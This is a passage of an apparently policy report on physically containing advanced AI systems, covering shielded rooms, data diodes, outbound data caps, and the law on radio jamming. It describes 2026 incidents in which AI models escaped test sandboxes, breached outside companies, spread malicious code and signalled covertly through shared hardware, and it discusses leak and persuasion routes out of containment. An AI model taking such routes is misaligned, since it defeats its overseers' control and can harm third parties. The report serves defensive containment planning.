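This arrangement works less well against an AI system trying to send a short message. One main use the Task Force envisions is AI models that design and run their own research experiments. The code they write runs in confined machines outside the weight enclaves, often without full human review. Shielded racks are compulsory only inside the enclaves, so the code most likely to misuse a server's hardware could run on servers protected only by the room's shielding. Laboratories are free to shield those racks too, and a laboratory that treats its own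 AI system as an adversary probably should.

In a government facility, an outside authority accredits the room, but the draft allows a company's own chief security officer or site manager to do it. The draft leaves open whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. For shielding, having an outside firm measure the finished room and racks would partly address this concern.

### A cap on outbound data

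The draft's strongest protection for weights is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the model is much larger than the outputs staff need. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory choose the limit.

A laboratory would have to cap outgoing data at about 254 kbit/s for the theft of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, to take at least a year. If one AI agent writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, at four characters each, its uncompressed output takes up 3.2 kbit/s, so the link could carry the output of about 80 agents. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents would have to send out only a small part of what they write. The draft suggests removing the models' intermediate reasoning or sending only summarised results.

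The cap also affects how much shielding is worth buying. A radio leak of 5 kbit/s would hardly shorten the theft, because it would add only 2% to the permitted flow. But data sent through a leak that staff don't know about would bypass any inspection of the permitted link. Even under the cap, a megabyte of source code would pass through the permitted link in about half a minute.

Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices. A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves data at an average of 93 million bits per second, far above the cap, but each delivery may take hours. Training across several sites normally requires frequent exchanges, so it may be infeasible, according to the draft. The draft's only suggestion, labelled speculative, is to synchronise the sites once a day by courier.

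### RAND's design for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes the same level of security for a simpler task. Its purpose-built facilities would only run trained models to answer questions. The design divides each facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs (formal methods).

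A data diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software can reverse the flow. But a model that answers questions needs data to travel both in and out, so there must be at least one outward path, and someone still has to control what passes along it.

RAND believes these facilities can be built now with proven technology, but also recommends detailed design and prototyping. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their software is fixed, their connections are limited and few people may enter. A research laboratory that changes its software every day would find these conditions much harder to accept.

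US civilian guidance is less demanding. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A summary by the law firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, quotes the draft as calling for "sometimes physical air-gapping" to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, which is a different purpose from containing a model.

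### How models got out in 2026

The best-known escape happened in July, when OpenAI was testing two models on their ability to hack. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models were running without their usual safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. They escaped through a software flaw and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

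InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, describes similar cases at other developers. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had breached real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and the code reached 15 systems before anyone removed it. Two of the companies learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them.

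OpenAI had a similar problem during testing with a partner, Irregular. Its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The name of one invented target also happened to match a real internet domain.

| Developer and date | Intended isolation | How the model got out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Sandbox for hacking tests | Software flaw |
| OpenAI, reported 29 July | Partner's simulated network | Environment connected to the internet by mistake |
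| Anthropic, three cases | Partner's test environment | Environment connected to the internet by mistake |
| Meta, confirmed in August | Test environment | Similar error |
| Moonshot AI | Sandbox based on a UK government test framework | Model got round the restrictions and copied answers from a public website |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training environment without internet access | Misconfigured address-lookup service (DNS) |

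A metal room would not have stopped any of these escapes unless the operator had also disconnected the cables. The July sandbox had no air gap. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a talk in which the security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan pointed out that the isolation was a software setting on a shared cloud computer. The models got around it through one internal service that someone had overlooked.

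These cases are strong evidence that network isolation often fails, but they provide little evidence of how well models could use radio. A model with an easy route through the network has no reason to try a harder one. Several of the tests asked the models to attack computer systems, so those tests are better evidence of ability than of a wish to escape. An operator would notice an escape by radio only if someone was monitoring for it.

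### OpenAI's offline training

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began separating riskier work from the internet after the July breach, so that one compromised program could no longer give access to the wider network. The company also removed vulnerable shared services.

On 20 September a model in training used a DNS error to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused its frontier training. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On 23 October OpenAI announced that it now trained all its most advanced models without live internet access. The models practise browsing on a stored copy of the web, which OpenAI calls an "offline world", and can contact only approved agents.

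The September escape also started from an offline world, so the later repairs matter more than the stored web pages. After July, OpenAI had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI then had AI agents look for vulnerabilities, and they found some in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since fixed software and tightened network restrictions.

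OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or whose use the monitors would easily notice. The agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines (software-simulated computers) and a hidden way to signal to one another through shared processor hardware. A shielded rack would not block that signalling, because the sender and receiver are both inside it.

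Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's models train without live internet access, but that some outside connections remain and full isolation is not yet feasible. The computers the models run on therefore do not have an air gap. Kitson also reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

These measures change networks, software and monitoring. They do not show whether any laboratory also shields or jams its servers, and a laboratory that did might keep it secret.

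### What to close first

Even excellent shielding is almost worthless if an attacker can copy the weights over an open network route. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes about nine minutes to copy over a wired connection of one billion bits per second, compared with three and a half years over a 5 kbit/s radio leak. Spending on the radio leak first would leave the weights exposed to the faster theft.

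The wired routes include the services behind each connection, so an operator could list every cable and still miss a logging service that forwards requests to the internet. OpenAI's experience suggests that skilled attackers, human or AI, should test each remaining service before anyone relies on it. If an outside connection is necessary, a data diode or a hardware rate cap is safer than a software rule because a model cannot change the hardware by hacking.

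The next priority should be known radios. Removing a wireless card or cellular modem is cheap and can close a link that carries millions of bits per second. Vaughan described a July attack on more than thirty small water systems in Minnesota whose control units were connected through mobile modems with default passwords. The attack did not require AI, and the operators could have stopped it without jammers by changing the passwords or removing the modems.

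Shielding and radio monitoring become worthwhile once the remaining wired routes are slow and closely watched. They address hidden transmitters and stray emissions, which can remain after known radios are removed. Jamming makes most sense after that, where a shield alone cannot weaken signals enough.

In September, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on a podcast that air gaps might not stop AI systems from communicating, since computers can exchange signals through heat. *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right* (Dellinger, 2026) accepts the technical point but argues that developers should deal with more realistic threats first. That order is right for a laboratory whose models still get out through misconfigured services. Brown's warning will matter more if laboratories close those routes and their models keep improving.

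Shielding may have to be planned before more important security work is finished. A laboratory can close a network service in a day, but a welded room needs space, floor strength and cable routes that an architect has to plan. A developer designing a data centre for 2029 therefore has reason to allow for shielding now, even if its network is not yet secure. Early planning would be less urgent if MIRI's untested design for adding enclosures to existing halls worked.

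### What isolation costs a laboratory

OpenAI says that training and most testing do not require the internet. If so, a laboratory can give its models stored web pages instead of internet access and lose little. Removing internet access for the researchers and for the services that keep the machines running is much harder.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

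The SL5 draft could avoid the first part of Adler's objection by letting researchers stay in San Francisco and work from an office on the isolated network, connected to the data centre by an encrypted link. But that office would have to be a Red Zone, with the same construction rules, a two-door entrance and no phones. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a hostile state, even with several encryption devices. If it can't, the first part of Adler's objection is more likely to hold.

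Staffing may be an even greater obstacle. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose posts InfoCom describes, wrote that thousands of researchers build, change and test the company's training environments. Read literally, the draft would require each of them who used the isolated network to have the top clearance or a constant escort. The Task Force reserves that clearance for people trusted with the weights, so a workable standard would probably need a lower clearance level for ordinary research rooms.

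The same engineer complained that nearly every post drew five to ten replies telling OpenAI simply to unplug its models. The engineer explained that training depends on many different tools and resources. This dependence makes disconnection slow, and each of those tools is also a possible way out for a model.

Changing an existing laboratory also interrupts its work. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July breach, it stopped research-cluster runs that could execute code or use internet tools, then reviewed them one by one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many tasks involving its Astra models stayed paused while staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety research.

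OpenAI has not published a figure for these delays, but at the $90,000 an hour estimated earlier for 100 idle groups of racks, a two-week pause would cost about $30 million. MIRI estimates that the parts to shield, jam and monitor the same 100 groups would cost $3.5 million to $15 million. The pause would cost less if the racks could do other work in the meantime, but the lost research time could still easily cost more than the parts. This favours building the isolation before a laboratory fills the racks.

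Adler's point about acting alone is harder to address with engineering. A company that isolates its researchers may fall behind rivals that do not. An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for every organisation that develops, runs or tests models capable of cyberattacks to disconnect them from the internet by default. It also proposes an international body to set containment standards and a public record of failures. Common rules would spread the burden across companies, but a laboratory could meet the letter's main demand, to disconnect models from the internet, without shielding its server racks.

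## The law on jamming and shielding

A company can generally build a metal room around its own computers, but in most countries it needs government permission to switch on a jammer inside that room. Radio law mainly regulates transmissions, and shielding doesn't transmit anything. The need for permission is a serious obstacle for MIRI's design, which relies on jammers to make up for modest shielding.

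### Shielding and emergency radios

The main legal limits on shielding come from building and fire rules. Many American local authorities adopt the International Fire Code, a model code that requires fire crews' radios to work inside new buildings. Editions of the code have set a minimum signal of −95 dBm across 95% of each floor. If the fire service's signal is −60 dBm outside, a room with 100 dB of shielding reduces it to −160 dBm, which is 65 dB below the minimum.

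Owners usually fix poor coverage with a repeater, which picks up the signal outside and retransmits it indoors. Around a contained AI system, a repeater would create a radio link through the shield. The code lets fire officials accept a wired emergency telephone system instead, or a repeater that starts only in an emergency. The wired system is safer for containment because anyone who could set off the fire alarm, including an AI system with access to the building's controls, could open the link through an automatic repeater. If officials insist on a repeater, the operator can have the alarm cut power to the servers before the repeater starts.

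Staff must also be able to get out in a fire, so the interlock on a two-door entrance has to release when the alarm sounds. Local officials decide many of these details, and a developer should get their agreement before welding the room.

### The US prohibitions and the federal exception

Three provisions of the Communications Act of 1934 apply to jammers. Section 301 prohibits operating a radio transmitter without authorisation from the FCC. It covers transmissions between two places in the same state, so keeping a jammer's signal inside one building would not obviously exempt it.

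Section 302a lets the FCC regulate devices that can emit enough radio energy to cause harmful interference. It also bans making, importing, selling, shipping or using devices that break the resulting rules. A developer could therefore break the law by importing a jammer, even if it never switched the jammer on.

Section 333 bans wilful or malicious interference with the communications of any station "licensed or authorized" under the Act, or operated by the US government. A mobile phone is protected even though its owner has no licence, because the FCC's rules extend a carrier's licence to its subscribers.

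At 2025 rates, the FCC could fine an unlicensed operator about $25,000 per violation or per day, up to about $188,000 for one continuing act. The government can also seize the equipment, and a first criminal conviction can bring up to a year in prison. The FCC notes that separate criminal laws cover smuggling illegal equipment into the country and interfering with military communications or satellites. The fines are small for a company whose racks cost $4 million each, so prosecution and seizure are probably stronger deterrents.

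Sellers risk much larger fines. In 2014 the FCC proposed fining C.T.S. Technology, a Chinese retailer, $34.9 million for marketing 285 jammer models to Americans. An AI developer that wanted jammers for hundreds of rack groups would have trouble finding a lawful supplier.

The Act exempts the federal government's own radio stations from section 301, and NTIA, which measured the prison jammers, manages their frequencies. Section 302a also exempts devices for the government's use. A federal agency that ran an AI cluster could therefore seek approval from within the government to use jammers. A government contract alone would probably not give a private developer the same freedom.

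### Two cases on private premises

Owning a building does not make it legal to jam signals inside it. In 2013 the FCC proposed to fine The Supply Room, an Alabama company, $144,000 for using jammers to keep employees off their phones at work. The wireless industry still cites the case as a precedent, as TIA (2026) did in comments opposing prison jammers.

Marriott paid $600,000 in 2014 to settle an FCC investigation into Wi-Fi blocking that did not involve a jammer. Staff at its Gaylord Opryland hotel in Nashville had used a Wi-Fi management system to send messages that disconnected guests' personal hotspots, while the hotel charged exhibitors up to $1,000 per device for its own Wi-Fi. Marriott maintained that it had acted lawfully to protect guests from rogue hotspots.

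This case is particularly relevant to AI laboratories because commercial systems that detect unauthorised Wi-Fi can often disconnect it as well. A laboratory may use such a system to find an unknown hotspot, but setting it to disconnect every hotspot automatically could put the laboratory in Marriott's position, because a hotspot might belong to the company next door.

The FCC's authority over Wi-Fi blocking is less settled than its authority over phone jamming. Wi-Fi devices operate without individual licences under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, and must accept interference from authorised stations. When the FCC proposed a $718,000 fine against M.C. Dean in 2015 for blocking hotspots at a Baltimore convention centre, two of the five commissioners dissented. In 2025, the FCC asked whether it could allow prisons to jam Wi-Fi without changing the devices' legal status, since they already lack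 protection from interference. Even if it could, the jammer would still need its own authorisation.

### The prison order of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to let state and local prisons jam smuggled phones. As its legal basis, the order creates a new category of unauthorised signals that includes those from contraband phones, according to *FCC Unanimously Approves Prison Jamming Order* (Neenan, 2026). The argument is that section 333 does not protect unauthorised transmissions.

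The FCC had explained the reasoning in September 2025, when it proposed the change. A carrier's licence covers its subscribers wherever the carrier may transmit, including inside a prison. The FCC therefore rejected the argument, made by some supporters of jamming, that a phone illegal under state law is automatically unauthorised under federal law. It proposed to remove the licence's coverage from any phone used in a prison against the law or the prison's own rules.

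A jammer would still need permission to transmit on the carriers' frequencies. Under the proposal, a prison or its contractor would normally lease the frequencies from the carriers. If a carrier refused to negotiate in good faith, the prison could apply for a separate licence to use that carrier's frequencies on site. The FCC would grant this licence conditionally and allow regular jamming only after reviewing on-site tests.

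Press reports describe these conditions in the final order:

- Prisons may jam only in areas the FCC has approved, and must test on site that the jamming causes no harmful interference outside them (Gantert).
- Operators need the "stop buzzer" described earlier (Gantert).
- Each prison has to submit its plan to the FCC, which will check that the jamming points into the prison and not towards its neighbours (Keith).
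- Safeguards track the equipment to prevent anyone from diverting it (Keith), and prisons have to notify officials if they move a jammer (Associated Press).

All three commissioners voted for the order, but Anna Gomez dissented from part of it. According to Gantert, she objected that the order did not make clear that prisons should not pass the cost of jamming on to inmates' families by charging more for authorised calls. The Associated Press reports that she also worried that poorly calibrated jammers could disrupt home security systems or emergency calls.

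Gomez had raised a more fundamental concern earlier, in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025). She supported the proposal's goal but pointed out that the Act expressly prohibits interference with authorised signals. Prison Legal News reports that she also feared unintended consequences from letting anyone outside the federal government operate jammers.

### Has the FCC stretched the statute?

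Keith reports that CTIA and carriers including AT&T and Verizon argued before the vote that the FCC lacked the authority to permit jamming. The FCC's own history supports their argument. Its staff had consistently read section 333 as banning jammers in state prisons, and its previous chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, repeated that view in 2024. Supporters of jamming had also largely conceded the point and asked Congress to change the law. Bills to do so failed, which makes it harder for the FCC to justify later reaching much the same result on its own.

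The FCC's best argument is that Congress left it to decide what to authorise. Section 303 lets it decide where stations may operate and which areas they serve, and Section 316 lets it modify existing licences in the public interest. If the FCC can refuse to license a phone network inside a prison, it seems odd that the agency could not withdraw permission for particular phones there.

But the jammers in the NTIA tests interfered with signals from base stations, which belong to licensed carriers. The FCC's reasoning therefore works only if the carrier also loses permission to serve the contraband phone. The proposal seems to accept this. It offered carriers a "safe harbor" from enforcement because they might otherwise break the law whenever a prisoner's phone connected. Carriers could object that this is a large change to licences they already hold, and courts have ruled that section 316 does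 not allow "fundamental" changes. The FCC considered the change too narrow to be fundamental.

The order's reasoning may also be circular, because if the FCC can withdraw protection from any signal it wants someone to jam, section 333 restrains private jammers but hardly restrains the FCC. A court would have to decide whether Congress intended that. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The order is therefore weak support for a broader exemption until it has survived a challenge or Congress has endorsed it.

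### Could the reasoning reach an AI data centre?

The order covers only prisons, so an AI developer cannot rely on it. FCC chairman Brendan Carr told reporters, "We aren't considering jamming outside this unique context," according to the Associated Press. However, the order's legal theory is not specific to prisons. The powers in section 303 apply to stations generally, so the FCC could in principle withdraw authorisation from phones inside a defined class of high-security data centres.

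An exemption for data centres would first need a way to decide which phones were unauthorised. Every US state has laws or regulations against phones in prisons. The proposed definition also covered phones that break a prison's own rules, but a government runs or oversees every prison. A private data centre might ban phones only in its employee handbook. If a company's own policy could remove federal protection from a phone, The Supply Room could have asked for the same exemption. A workable exemption would probably need a government list of eligible sites, or a law that made it an offence to bring a transmitter into them.

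A direct copy of the prison rule would also not cover many of the relevant signals. The FCC said its proposal would withdraw authorisation only from phones and similar equipment on licensed networks. It would not affect Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or devices that use dedicated satellite frequencies. The FCC asked for comments on how to deal with these, including whether prisons needed to jam them at all. A data centre with the same exemption could jam a cellular modem but not a Wi-Fi card.

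Section 333 may give the least protection to the most worrying device, a purpose-built transmitter that has no licence and breaks the Part 15 limits. Such a device is not "licensed or authorized", so jamming it should not violate section 333. But a defender who jams a whole band cannot know that only such a device is using it. The noise would also disrupt an approved phone, a neighbour's Wi-Fi or a contractor's radio on that band. Even if no other device were affected, the jammer would still violate sections 301 and 302a.

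### A jammer inside a metal room

A jammer in a shielded room can still disrupt receivers outside if the shielding is too weak. Suppose a 1-watt jammer fills a 20 MHz channel at 2.4 GHz, and a neighbour's receiver is 10 metres away. With 100 dB of shielding, the escaping noise arrives 29 dB below the receiver's thermal noise, so the neighbour would not notice it. With 50 dB of shielding, it arrives 21 dB above the thermal noise and could disrupt a weak signal.

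The FCC's general limit for unlicensed transmitters is another benchmark. Above 960 MHz, it corresponds to about 75 billionths of a watt per megahertz. The jammer in the example produces 50 thousandths of a watt per megahertz, so the enclosure has to reduce the escaping noise by about 58 dB to meet the limit. A 100-watt jammer would need 78 dB of shielding. A good welded room could achieve either figure, but a cheap mesh room could not.

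This argument would fail with the door open, because the noise would exceed the limit by a factor of more than half a million. A switch that turns off the jammer when the door opens would therefore strengthen the legal case but weaken security, since the jammer is most useful when the shield has a gap. A two-door entrance largely avoids this conflict, and a switch that turned off the servers along with the jammer would cover the remaining cases.

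Even a perfect enclosure might not satisfy section 302a, because that section applies to devices *capable* of causing harmful interference, and someone could take the jammer out of its metal room. The FCC has considered a similar argument from Detection Innovation Group, which claimed in 2022 that its prison jammer was weak enough to operate under Part 15. The FCC's 2025 proposal would have refused Part 15 certification to every jammer intended for prisons, however weak, partly to keep cheap hand-held jammers off the market. FCC (2025), a news release about the proposal, says that even approved prison jammers would have to go through equipment authorisation.

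Engadget's *FCC chair wants to let prisons jam illegal cellphones* describes the same worry, that more jammers in circulation would give criminals more chances to get one. Good shielding does not address that worry. A better proposal is to build the jammer permanently into the enclosure, make it stop working if anyone removes it, and register each unit, as prisons have to do. The FCC would still have to approve such a product, and no existing category seems to fit it.

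A prototype might be easier to authorise than a permanent installation. The FCC allowed South Carolina's demonstration in 2008, long before it let state prisons use jammers routinely. A developer could request temporary permission to test MIRI's design in one well-shielded room, then use the leakage measurements to argue for a permanent rule.

### What a private operator can do now

Several parts of the combined design need no jammer, and some of its noise sources are not radio transmitters. MIRI's ultrasonic jamming, for example, uses sound. The noise added to power cables would mostly be below 150 kHz, the frequency at which the FCC's general limits on mains-borne noise begin. An operator would still have to check how much radio energy the cables emitted.

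| Measure | Likely position of a private US operator | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metal enclosure | Lawful | Must satisfy building and fire officials |
| Receive-only radio monitoring | Lawful | Transmits nothing, but recording other people's calls can break wiretap law |
| Managed access for phones | Possible with carriers' consent and FCC approval | Transmits on frequencies that carriers have licensed |
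| Disconnecting unknown Wi-Fi hotspots | Unlawful in the FCC's view | Section 333 and the Marriott case |
| Radio jamming | Unlawful without special authorisation | Sections 301 and 302a, and often 333 |
| Noise on power cables, or ultrasound | Probably lawful | Not radio jamming if little radio energy escapes |

Managed access has the clearest legal route of any measure that transmits a signal. The FCC has processed more than 1,900 leases for managed access and detection systems in prisons across 31 states. The simplified leasing procedure is only for prisons, but a carrier may lease its frequencies for any purpose its licence permits. A data centre would need an agreement with every carrier whose signal reaches the building, and those agreements would give it no control over Wi-Fi or purpose-built radios.

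Carriers could also block their own signals. In 2020 the FCC asked whether a carrier could do this around a prison without violating section 333. The industry objected, and T-Mobile argued that such "self-jamming" could still count as intentional interference. A carrier might be more willing to reduce its coverage of a remote data centre, which doesn't require transmitting noise.

### Britain, Europe and international rules

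Section 8 of Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 requires a licence or an exemption for radio equipment, much like section 301 in US law, but the Act is stricter about interference. Section 68 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, to use any apparatus for the purpose of interfering with wireless telegraphy, even if the disrupted signal is unauthorised. The FCC's reasoning about contraband phones would therefore fail under section 68, as would the argument that a hidden transmitter was already illegal.

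Parliament passed a separate law for prisons, the Prisons (Interference with Wireless Telegraphy) Act 2012. It lets ministers authorise the person in charge of a prison to interfere with radio signals to block, detect or investigate illicit phones. Ministers must also give directions to prevent disproportionate interference outside the prison. A 2018 law lets them authorise phone companies to do this work too. Neither law covers data centres, so a British AI developer would probably need a new Act to jam signals. That would be slower than an FCC order but less vulnerable to a claim that the regulator had exceeded its powers.

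In the European Union, common rules govern which products companies may sell, but national law largely determines who may use a jammer. Directive 2014/30/EU, on electromagnetic compatibility, requires equipment to limit the disturbance it causes to radio and other devices, and jammers are designed to cause such disturbance. CEPT, a body of European telecommunications authorities that includes every EU state and the UK, has recommended that its members ban the sale and use of jammers, with narrow official exceptions. France also bans possession. Its exceptions cover public order, defence, national security and the justice system. A French AI cluster that the state treated as a defence facility might qualify, but an ordinary commercial one would not.

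Other countries have also made exceptions for prisons, with mixed results. According to the FCC, Australia ran successful trials and has allowed jammers at certain prisons for years. New Zealand removed a system that interfered with prison officers' safety alarms. In Argentina, Brazil and Chile, people living near urban prisons have had blocked or poor-quality calls. All these exceptions are for public institutions, so they offer little precedent for a private data centre.

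The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use between countries, sets rules for states. Article 45 of its constitution requires stations to avoid causing harmful interference to other members' radio services that follow ITU regulations. The ITU defines harmful interference as interference that endangers a safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service operating under those regulations. Jamming noise that stays inside a metal room should not meet that definition. The regulations also forbid "unnecessary transmissions" and require governments to license private transmitters. A government that had approved jammers for containment could argue that their transmissions were necessary.

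ITU rules are therefore unlikely to prevent states from using MIRI's design to verify an AI treaty. National law would be the larger obstacle, because each participating country would have to authorise the inspectors' jammers. In the United States and Britain, the safest way to do this would be to include the permission in the legislation implementing the treaty.

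## When physical containment is justified

Most data centres would have no use for jammers even if the law allowed them. Physical containment here means a metal enclosure, radio monitoring and possibly jamming around an air-gapped computer. It costs money and slows people down. People disagree about when it is worthwhile, partly over cost and partly over which adversary matters most.

### Building before the need is certain

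The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to prepare now because buildings take years to construct. Thiergart and colleagues expect the need to arise mainly at a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They argue that by then a model would be more valuable for speeding up the laboratory's own research than for serving customers. If they are right, the laboratory would lose less by isolating that model than by isolating a commercial one today, because the model's main users would already be on the isolated network.

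The draft cites forecasts from OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive that this stage is only a few years away. Both companies have a commercial interest in such forecasts, but a laboratory that waits for certainty may not have a suitable building in time.

Buying shielding parts in advance can be worthwhile even if they are unlikely to be needed. At the $90,000 an hour estimated earlier, leaving 100 groups of racks idle for six months while builders add shielding would cost about $390 million. MIRI's upper estimate for the parts to contain those groups is $15 million. On these figures, buying early is worthwhile if the chance of needing the parts is above about 4%. This assumes that the laboratory would stop work until the shielding was ready, because buying early saves no idle time if the laboratory would carry on unshielded.

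The main risk of building early is building the wrong thing, because the draft does not yet specify whether each weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer can limit that risk by reserving space now and buying doors and filters later.

### Buying time

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-leader, called for containment strong enough to stop a misaligned model from immediately copying itself elsewhere or taking over the data centre. But Thiergart also said, "I think we cannot contain ASI" (artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people). In this view, no design could hold such a system indefinitely, but strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

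Shielding would mainly delay the system from copying itself. It would be less effective against short messages, which even a slow leak can carry. A superintelligent system might not need a leak, because it could persuade one of the staff who read its permitted output to help, and shielding does not prevent that.

Containment can also create false confidence. Suppose a shield halves the chance that a dangerous training run ends in an escape. If managers then approve twice as many such runs, they should expect as many escapes as before. Operators also sometimes trust barriers that don't work. In several of the 2026 escapes described earlier, they thought a test environment was offline when it was connected to the internet.

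Testing the barrier is a better answer to this problem than giving up on containment. According to the company statement in ETV Bharat, OpenAI has made large-scale attacks by its own AI agents part of its safety cases, the arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed securely. A laboratory with a radio barrier should test it the same way. Until someone has tried hard to get a signal through the shield, managers should not count the shield as a reason to approve a riskier run.

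### Slower research and acting alone

Critics and supporters of SL5 agree on many of its drawbacks. Thiergart said that the extreme separation of information usual in secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs", and that AI engineers do not want to move to data centres in the desert. In response, the Task Force proposes adapting government methods. Steven Adler objects that the safety benefit may not justify the burden for a company that acts alone.

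Developers have slowed or restricted some of their work without waiting for a common rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, partly to secure its research environments. InfoCom reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced offline training. That two rivals took similar steps within a month weakens Adler's objection to measures that take a few weeks. A permanent move into offices without phones or outside connections would be a much larger sacrifice, and neither company has announced one.

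Thiergart suggested that governments offer cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. The exemptions would have to be chosen carefully, because some building rules exist so that firefighters' radios work indoors.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes two tests for a policy. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories, and it should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks of automated AI research never appear. Subsidising space for future shielding could pass both tests. Forcing every developer to put its racks in shielded metal rooms next year would fail the second because of the cost.

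### Checkable limits between rival states

Supporters of a treaty favour containment because a state that limits its own AI development needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that governments should prepare to halt or restrict dangerous AI work, mainly by controlling AI chips. They rate periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres as technologically ready.

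That rating is too generous if the monitoring has to establish what the chips are computing. MIRI's later survey found that such monitoring depends on closing the hidden paths around the inspectors' equipment, and nobody has built the defences it proposes. Closing those paths also would not stop a state from obeying the rules at every declared site while training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, so shielding only makes sense alongside a reliable count of chips. Barnett and colleagues consider tracking shipments feasible, but say that chips able to verify their own location are far from ready.

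They also acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand international government authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous systems after release would require more invasive measures and might not work at all. This is a reasonable argument for developing inspection methods now, but a weaker one for installing them everywhere before any states have agreed on limits.

### Four conditions

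Physical containment is worth its cost at a particular site if four conditions hold:

1. Someone could do grave harm with the model or its secrets, or the model could do grave harm by communicating with the outside.
2. The operator has closed the wired routes, or made them so slow and well guarded that radio is the easiest route left.
3. Tests show a gain over cheaper steps, such as banning phones and removing radios.
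4. The barrier does not unduly endanger neighbours, staff or emergency calls.

A rough calculation can help decide whether the harm is grave enough. For a site with 1,000 racks, the earlier upper estimate was $19 million for parts, and ten guard posts would add $20 million over four years. If a theft would cost $1 billion, containment pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft over those four years by about four percentage points. For a $10 billion loss, 0.4 points is enough. Money is a poor measure of some losses, though. Thiergart points out that whoever steals a model's weights can remove its safety training, which could put many people other than the developer at risk.

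Shielding gains little while a faster wired route is open. Once the operator has closed that route, the advantage of shielding over cheaper steps depends on which signal the operator needs to block. In the earlier example of a server that radiated a billionth of a watt, the operator needed only about 6 dB of shielding against a receiver 100 metres away. Moving the fence out to 200 metres would have the same effect. A planted 100-milliwatt transmitter would require 86 dB against a receiver at 100 metres, which no practical fence could provide. An operator who has good reason to rule out planted transmitters may therefore not need a metal room.

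The risk of harm to other people comes mainly from jamming. A jammer can disrupt phones and emergency radios, and it exposes staff to radio energy. International guidelines limit the general public's average exposure at Wi-Fi frequencies to 10 watts per square metre. A 100-watt jammer with a plain aerial produces about 8 watts per square metre at one metre and 32 at half a metre, and reflections from metal walls could raise both figures. Technicians would have to switch off both the jammer and the servers before working nearby.

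| | Public chatbot service | Laboratory training a model with critical cyber capability | Site under treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm possible | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes, if the treaty covers dangerous work |
| Wired routes closed | No, because customers use them | Not yet at OpenAI | Yes, if monitors cover every cable |
| Measured gain over cheaper steps | Probably small | Untested | Untested |
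| No undue harm to others | Shielding yes, jamming doubtful | Shielding yes, jamming only with permission and tests | The same, but the owner may also fear spying |
| Sensible next step | Remove radios and guard the network | Shield a small test cluster | Build a prototype and attack it |

### A public chatbot service

A chatbot service has to send data to its customers. If a million customers each receive 100 tokens a second, their uncompressed replies add up to about 3.2 billion bits per second. A cap on outgoing data high enough to allow that traffic would also allow the weights of a trillion-parameter model to be copied out in about 42 minutes. A 5 kbit/s radio leak carries about as much data as the replies to one or two customers.

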